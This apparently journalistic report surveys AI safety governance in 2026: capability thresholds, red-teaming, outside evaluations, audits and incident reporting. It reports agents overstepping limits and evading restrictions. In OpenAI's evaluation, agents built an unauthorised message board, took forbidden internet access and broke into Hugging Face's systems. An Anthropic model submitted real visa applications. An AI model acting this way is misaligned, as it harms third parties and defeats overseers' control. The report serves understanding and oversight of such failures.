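The word "treats" reflects a precaution that Anthropic first took in 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and made it because the model's improving test results no longer gave enough reassurance. By September 2026 the lower threshold was hardly in dispute. Three weeks before Opus 5.5, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

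The higher threshold was a closer call, and Anthropic decided it for Opus 5.5 largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the whole set of tests. Opus 5.5 also had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to stand in for a rare expert. Comparison is a sensible way to assess a model that resembles its predecessor, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier verdict, which Anthropic had reached "with some uncertainty".

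In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds closer to the top threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, than to the present test of whether a model can replace a specialist.

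The next model in the series was Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The card for this model includes an exercise in which teams used it on scientific problems and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by a writer who reviews these documents regularly, quotes the main results:

- The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
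- In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In a scenario about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so.
- No report on any model so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

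Some of this evidence supports the view that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled since September, and most participants thought they had depended on the model. Anthropic gave more weight to the low feasibility scores and the poor judgement, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The wording of the threshold supports that decision, and Mowshowitz agreed with it. A world-leading specialist is valuable mainly for knowing which ideas will work, so a model that can't tell good ideas from bad ones is a poor replacement, however quickly it reads the literature. But the exercise resembles the threat only loosely. The threshold describes a team with millions of dollars, which could spend months discarding a model's bad ideas, while the participants' answers suggest that they had 16 hours. Some of the participants' difficulties came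 from the software around the model, which a determined group could replace.

Mowshowitz mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed its decision. The company gathers a lot of data and then, in his view, decides by feel. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he doubts that it would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Outside testing did little to fill this gap for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) tested the model before release, but looked at the model's effect on AI research and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

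It is also unclear how much would have changed if Anthropic had decided the other way. Under its July policy, a model that crosses CB-2 needs protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, applied to a wider range of uses. Anthropic would also study the most worrying threats and share policy recommendations with governments. But Opus 5.5 already had what Anthropic calls "expanded" biological safeguards, the same ones it used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The policy recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, including much stronger security for model weights, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. Finding that Opus 5.5 had crossed CB-2 might therefore have created more work for the company without holding back the release.

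The safeguards also required judgement, because the threshold did not determine how strict they should be. Their main component is a set of classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Blocking too little may let an attacker through, but blocking too much prevents biologists from using the model for ordinary work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

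Anthropic partly addresses this problem by selling one model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. The release decision then depends partly on how well the company vets its customers and on whether the filters are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filter coverage from May 2025 to April 2026.

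### The harms that have no threshold

Action 1 of the G7 code covers weapons and cyberattacks, but also harmful bias, breaches of privacy and threats to democratic values. Few of these wider harms appear in the safety frameworks. METR's list of the risks each company covers includes discriminatory outputs for Cohere, large-scale discrimination and manipulation for Nvidia, and harmful manipulation, which could affect elections, for Google DeepMind. No entry mentions privacy. Of these three companies, only Google DeepMind has capability thresholds, so only its framework ties a harm of this kind to a set level of capability.

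Governments did much of the narrowing themselves. At Seoul they asked companies for frameworks on severe risks, and companies wrote them. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the Bletchley Park summit, has also narrowed. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues restricted it to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI ability, where they thought rigorous analysis would be most useful, and left the broader concerns to other bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel.

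Anthropic similarly says it wants to keep its own policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. Thresholds also suit some dangers better than others. The first serious misuse of a model to make a weapon could be irreversible, so it makes sense to agree on a stopping point in advance. Bias is present to some degree in every language model, so a rule to halt whenever it appeared would halt work on all of them. Developers have to keep measuring and reducing it instead.

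That doesn't explain why a company couldn't set a maximum acceptable level. Anthropic already measures political bias, social bias in answering questions, and election integrity, but its card for Mythos 5.1 puts these tests in a separate chapter from those under its scaling policy. The card for Opus 5.5 shows the effect of this separation. It reports that in long conversations, the model handled requests about tracking and surveillance, and about influence operations, less safely than Opus 5 had. Anthropic published the finding and released the model. The decline may have been too small to justify a delay, but Anthropic had published no limit that would let outsiders judge.

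Some severe risks fall outside the thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models' risks leaves cyberattacks out of its core analysis. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include. The company still tests for hacking ability and blocks dangerous requests. With Opus 5.5, it temporarily set its cyber filters more cautiously than usual, accepting that they would block some harmless work.

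Frameworks are weaker still on dangers nobody has listed yet, although the G7 code's call to identify risks should cover those too. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve companies close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that tests only for weapons, hacking and automated research could miss a different danger and still get reassuring results.

### Whether thresholds should be numbers

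The Seoul commitments require thresholds that can be checked. Numbers would be one way to make them checkable, but Bengio and colleagues find that company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and they object to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" used without a measurable condition. They did their study at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework.

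They would prefer a company to state the highest probability it will accept of a disaster of a given severity. A company that doesn't do this still accepts some level of risk, but that level is implicit in its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. A published figure would also make it obvious if the company later lowered its standards.

Developers reply that the science isn't ready. Microsoft uses descriptive thresholds because they give it flexibility across different models and settings while understanding of frontier risks is still "nascent and evolving". Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

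The developers have a point about probabilities. Aviation and nuclear power, two of the industries from which SaferAI took its criteria, have decades of accidents to learn from. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so if a company promised to keep the chance of one below 1 in 10,000 a year, its estimate of that chance would be mostly opinion. The figure could mislead people into thinking that somebody had measured it.

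Test scores are easier to measure, and xAI and Magic rely on them more heavily than most developers. An outsider with access to the model and the test could repeat the measurement. But like G42's benchmarks, test scores may predict the dangerous ability poorly. Developers can also train a model to do well or badly on a benchmark, and benchmarks become less informative as models improve, as Anthropic found with its test of influence campaigns.

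Anthropic has nevertheless put numbers into one threshold, for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because gains multiply, doubling the speed squares the yearly improvement. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, so doubling the speed would make it about 81 times more effective.

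Whether this threshold has been crossed is already disputed. In September Anthropic reported that it saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing a METR estimate published a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two sides may be measuring different things, since Anthropic points out in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

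That argument remains unsettled, but the figure of two makes clear what each side would need to show. Decisions based on the biology threshold are much harder for critics to challenge. The reports scored no higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic has not said whether a 5 or an 8 would have changed its decision.

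## Red-teaming and testing by outsiders

A developer that chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and interprets the results may repeat the same mistake at every stage. Both codes call for outside testers as a partial remedy. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should also consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments, "as appropriate". The governments did not specify how much outsiders should be allowed to see, who should pay them, or what a company should do with an unwelcome result.

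### How a red-team exercise works

Evaluations usually consist of fixed tasks whose scores a developer can compare across models. Red-teaming is more open-ended. Testers have a goal, such as getting a model to help with a cyberattack, and try whatever they think might work.

The developer starts by setting the scope. For an agent that can browse the web and operate a computer, one question might be whether a hostile web page can make it send a user's files to a stranger. The scope also covers what counts as a successful attack, what the testers must leave alone, and which version of the model they will test. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the testers may be attacking a version the public will never use.

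The developer then chooses the testers. Its own staff know the system and can look inside it. Outsiders may have skills the company lacks, such as virology or fluency in a less common language, and they have no stake in the launch date. A company can also use one AI model to attack another thousands of times, far more than people could, but somebody still has to decide which of the successful attacks would matter in real life.

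What testers can learn depends on their access, including whether the model's safeguards are on. Removing the relevant safeguards is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But this makes a poorly isolated test environment dangerous, and Claude models broke into real systems during several such tests. Testers may also need to give an agent tools, files and hours of running time to see what it can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

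A red-team test that finds no flaws is weaker evidence of safety if the testers had little time. If 20 people fail to break a safeguard in a week, it will probably resist casual attempts, but it might not resist a determined group that spends months on it.

When an attack works, the tester logs the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the success rate. Models respond differently from one attempt to the next, and engineers can't easily fix a problem they can't reproduce. Someone grades the finding by severity and assigns it to an engineer, who may retrain the model, adjust a filter or remove the agent's access to a tool. If the company accepts the risk instead, it should record who decided that and why.

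The testers then repeat the original attack and try variations on it. A company that skips this step because the launch is close may have blocked only one wording of a request that still works when phrased differently.

### What outside evaluators receive

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When developers share more, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also heavily influence the timing and scope of these assessments, and what the evaluator publishes.

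METR discloses more about its terms than most evaluators, so its work with Anthropic gives a fairly clear idea of what an outsider can get:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other internal materials. METR also got written answers and interviews with staff.
- In March 2026, for a review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.
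- Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) could run tests on the model for 10 business days and read its written reasoning. Anthropic also provided the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked for METR from a single document, the internal version of that report.
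- In November came METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic opened up the private version of the same report and extensive other data.

Access to a model's written reasoning is valuable because it can reveal that the model suspects a test or is looking for a shortcut. But for Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and ran only a few tests of its own. It checked Anthropic's conclusions much more than its measurements, so it could easily have repeated any mistake in Anthropic's benchmark scores.

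None of these arrangements gave METR full control over what it published. Anthropic could edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, although METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also redact or veto the October review, but did neither. Under the November terms, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether important findings depended on it. These terms are much better for readers, because a company with a veto can block an unfavourable review without anyone outside knowing it existed.

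Other companies have also given METR access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that work inside the companies. Tests before a public release can easily miss these risks, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, or may never release it.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the Seoul signatories. In a report on its members' practices in third-party assessments, it says that outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise, "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). In another report, it adds that they can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure the right abilities. These are sensible uses of outsiders, but they leave the company's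 own team in charge of the assessment.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself uncover problems. While gathering transcripts for METR to study, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which led it to a fourth case of unauthorised access.

### Testing by the UK and US institutes

Unlike most private evaluators, government institutes can offer developers classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The two most important are the UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and CAISI in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

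The best public example of the full red-team cycle comes from this kind of cooperation. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was working with. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

The UK institute also gets versions of models that the public can't use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. At the time of the Seoul summit, most of the developers that had promised the institute early access had not yet provided it.

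Less is public about American testing in late 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Thirty days would be roughly twice the time METR had with Mythos 5.1, but testers may learn less about a model's dangerous abilities in a month with all its safeguards on than in a week with none.

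The Seoul text refers to each company's home government, but the UK institute's best-known work has been on American models. This reflects where the expertise is, and it also makes the arrangement depend on foreign companies' continued cooperation. The institute can't compel them to hand over a model and has no power of its own to stop a release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models between February and July. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the assessment's implications for cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

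Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating by arguing that Anthropic's models probably can't do much in secret, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely across a model's behaviour as a whole. The report also argues that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Because these claims are separate, the argument can still hold if one of them is weak, provided that the others are sound.

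Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train the models well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

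METR agreed largely because the model's ability was limited, which offers protection only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic had already released two newer models by the time the review came out. A developer that wanted lasting reassurance would need to strengthen the other layers of protection, which METR trusted less.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about AI automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and other evidence that had emerged since the model's release. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

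These reviews seem to affect what Anthropic writes. In March, METR (2026) assessed two successive versions of the report on Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed the original version of a report and expected Anthropic to publish changes. Better documents are valuable, but they are easier to deliver than changes to a model or a launch date.

The November work shows how much can depend on withheld material. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The difference matters because a doubling of progress is one of the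 conditions in Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying assessment of research speed, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, and publishing the details could even make the race between developers more dangerous. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR found hard to interpret.

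### How often companies respond in public

Outside testing has little value if nobody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026, offers the most direct evidence on this. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, most of which didn't call for a response from a particular company. They then narrowed the list:

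- 211 were adverse findings from tests of an identifiable model or developer, and described what could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.
- 179 findings met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.
- Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

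A company counted as responding only if it took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said publicly that it did so because of the finding. The 86% would therefore include a company that promptly fixed a flaw without announcing it, and one that announced a fix without crediting the evaluator.

The researchers also couldn't count findings that stayed private. If an evaluator reports a problem in confidence and the company fixes it before release, the public may never hear about it. The same is true if the company ignores the problem and prevents the evaluator from publishing. The study therefore can't establish how often companies act on outside findings, only that the public can rarely see them do so, with 25 documented responses to significant findings in about three and a half years.

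That is a poor record for companies that promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, because documenting a fix would usually take little work. Software companies routinely credit researchers who report security flaws. AI developers have good reason to delay publishing some details, particularly if other models share the weakness, but they could still acknowledge that an outside evaluator found a problem and that they fixed it.

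### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from a developer's employees, who know which tests went badly and which documents to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of how freely those employees can talk.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further detail about what the three had done, but said its work requires a high degree of trust.

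The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a security incident in July. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he hadn't received any more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

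Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly when the disclosure embarrasses it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the policies and the messages.

The dismissals may affect other employees the same way regardless of who is right. The three said they feared that talk about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. An engineer who doesn't know exactly why the researchers were dismissed may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what employees may share with evaluators and whom they should ask when they're unsure.

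### A proposal for graded audits

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Brundage and colleagues had set out a plan for such audits in January. An auditor would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

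Audits vary in how much confidence they justify, so the plan has four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for every developer within about a year of the state of the art.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and takes in risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
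- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

Grading is useful because people tend to treat any outside review as proof of safety. METR's November assessment, which drew on extensive internal data, deserves more trust than its October review, which used one document. The plan also calls for audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, so findings about July's models would not automatically apply to September's.

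Cost and a lack of expertise are two obstacles. Auditors need to understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and few organisations have people with all of these skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. They also want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research that would make the two highest levels affordable. Even AAL-2 could be a heavy burden for a small developer, but the leading companies already go through financial audits, and a safety audit would cost little compared with what they spend on training models.

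Secrecy is harder to deal with, since the most informative evidence is often what a competitor would most like to have. Under the plan, a few auditors could read sensitive material at the company's offices under strict confidentiality agreements, or use AI to summarise it. Directors would see the full audit, and the public would get a shorter or redacted version. This would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would still have to take the auditor's word for much of what the audit found, as they did in November.

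In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to verify. Cotra sees a valuable role for outside evaluators, but wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop proper standards. This is a convincing objection to relying on an auditor's overall verdict about loss of control, but it applies much less to simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or restricted access to its model weights.

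Auditors may also be too close to the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

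The comparison with banks supports Gyges, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. But METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and October, so it doesn't seem to simply approve whatever the company writes. The more serious weakness is that METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient one. People would have to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. METR did the Mythos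 5.1 evaluation without pay, but Anthropic still supplied most of the evidence and could edit the summary. Some contributors to the proposal have an interest in it, since they work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out such audits.

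## Finding, recording and reporting incidents

Safety tests can cause incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a security evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested had filed visa applications on a live US government website.

Action 2 of the G7 code, read literally, covers neither case, because it concerns incidents after release and both happened during internal testing. Action 4, on sharing information and reporting incidents, is not limited to incidents after release, but it sets no deadline and no minimum that a company must share. The Seoul signatories said only that they would work "toward information sharing".

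### What counts as an incident

The OECD, which runs the questionnaire on the G7 code, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If harm is plausible but hasn't happened, the event is an AI hazard.

The OECD's public monitor applies these labels to news reports. After the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classed the event as less than an incident because nobody had yet suffered harm. The monitor is useful for spotting trends, but it depends on what journalists find out. Its entries, such as OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026),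 include AI-generated summaries and a warning that they do not represent official OECD views.

The US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) define a "control incident" without requiring harm. In their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), one occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. An attacker tricking the agent with hidden instructions doesn't count, because somebody did direct the agent. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

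The 20 visa applications show why the choice of definition matters. The government processed none of them, so they would be hard to call an incident under the OECD's definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks they closely resemble a control incident. A company that logged only harm could therefore leave out the events that would best warn it of a more serious failure.

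In 2025 the OECD also proposed a common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria, so that governments could compare cases from different countries. The format does not seem to have become standard practice. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their policy memo on New York's AI law, Matias and Zhang (2026) still argue that no standards exist for AI incidents and that transparency efforts will be unreliable without them.

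### From an alert to a changed test

The US agencies' document, published in October, is the most detailed official guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

Much of the work happens before an incident. The developer gives each agent only the access it needs, preferably limits it to a list of approved websites, and builds a way to stop it quickly. Staff practise responding to incidents in drills. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses, so a test environment that would contain an ordinary program may not contain an agent.

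Software that monitors network traffic may detect an incident, or an AI model may flag suspicious plans in another model's reasoning. An engineer may also notice something odd, or another company may report an intruder. The agencies recommend setting up a channel for outside reports.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, serve a similar purpose. OpenAI launched one in April 2023, before the White House pledges and the G7 code, but it initially excluded problems with the content of its models' responses. In 2024 Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for methods that could reliably get past a model's safeguards. These schemes suit flaws that the public can reach, but they would be unlikely to catch an agent misbehaving inside a company's test environment.

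Someone then has to judge how serious the event is. The US agencies suggest considering what the agent did without instruction and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. They ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they leave further work on scoring for later. Near-misses need scores too, because busy staff will tend to put unscored ones aside.

Staff may contain an incident by stopping the run, cancelling the agent's passwords and restricting access to the model. They also need to preserve the logs, because a hasty clean-up can destroy evidence. Investigators use the logs to reconstruct the agent's actions, find the cause and search earlier runs for similar behaviour.

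The company tells the people affected, then the government, and finally the public. In practice these steps overlap, since a company whose systems are under attack can't wait for a finished investigation. Before the tests resume, the developer should check that its new controls work. It should also change the test if the instructions or the task encouraged the behaviour.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

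OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. An internal research model caused most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main events were as follows:

- Late May: An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that should have been working separately could exchange information. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access.
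- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal service. Staff removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, and security evaluations resumed.
- 11–12 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.
- 19 July: A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff began stopping evaluation runs.
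- 20 July: OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its models' role.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a full technical report.

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore noticed the intrusion first. Its security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI got in touch, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. OpenAI alerted Hugging Face eight days after the intrusion began.

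The earlier failure was in triage. People inside OpenAI had seen the warning signs in May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security problem in one service, when the models had repeatedly gotten around their restrictions. Rebuilding the service happened to clear the message board, and the agents made another within days.

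OpenAI also had software that monitored models' reasoning, which it ran during many training runs and most internal coding work but not during these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Still, the finding suggests that extending an existing procedure to internal tests could have prevented much of the harm.

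The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It notified Hugging Face, the supplier of the flawed internal software, and the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used. It also briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

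OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). In late July, Hugging Face published its own 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI faced heavy pressure to publish more.

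The later report was important because anyone who had read only the first announcement would not have learned about the missed chance to prevent the break-in. In that announcement, in July, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warnings from May, which it may not have known about yet.

OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that the G7 code influenced the company. Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating, so OpenAI might have struggled to keep its role secret. It is harder to explain that way why the August report was so detailed, although by then customers, security researchers and governments were all asking questions.

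OpenAI made several changes to its procedures:

- It restricted access to the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August.
- It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, when a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.
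- It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
- For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The 30-minute rule turns a general commitment into a working procedure. It has a time limit and a default, so an engineer who is unsure can stop an expensive run without first proving that the danger is real. Outsiders can't see how often staff follow it.

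OpenAI also changed how it trains models to handle tasks they can't finish. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely. This matters for test design because developers include very hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability.

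### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic's case also began with a task that the model couldn't complete as intended. The model had to fill out a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete.

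According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that its models had misused the department's website. A department official said that the model had not compromised any systems. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified the other affected agencies.

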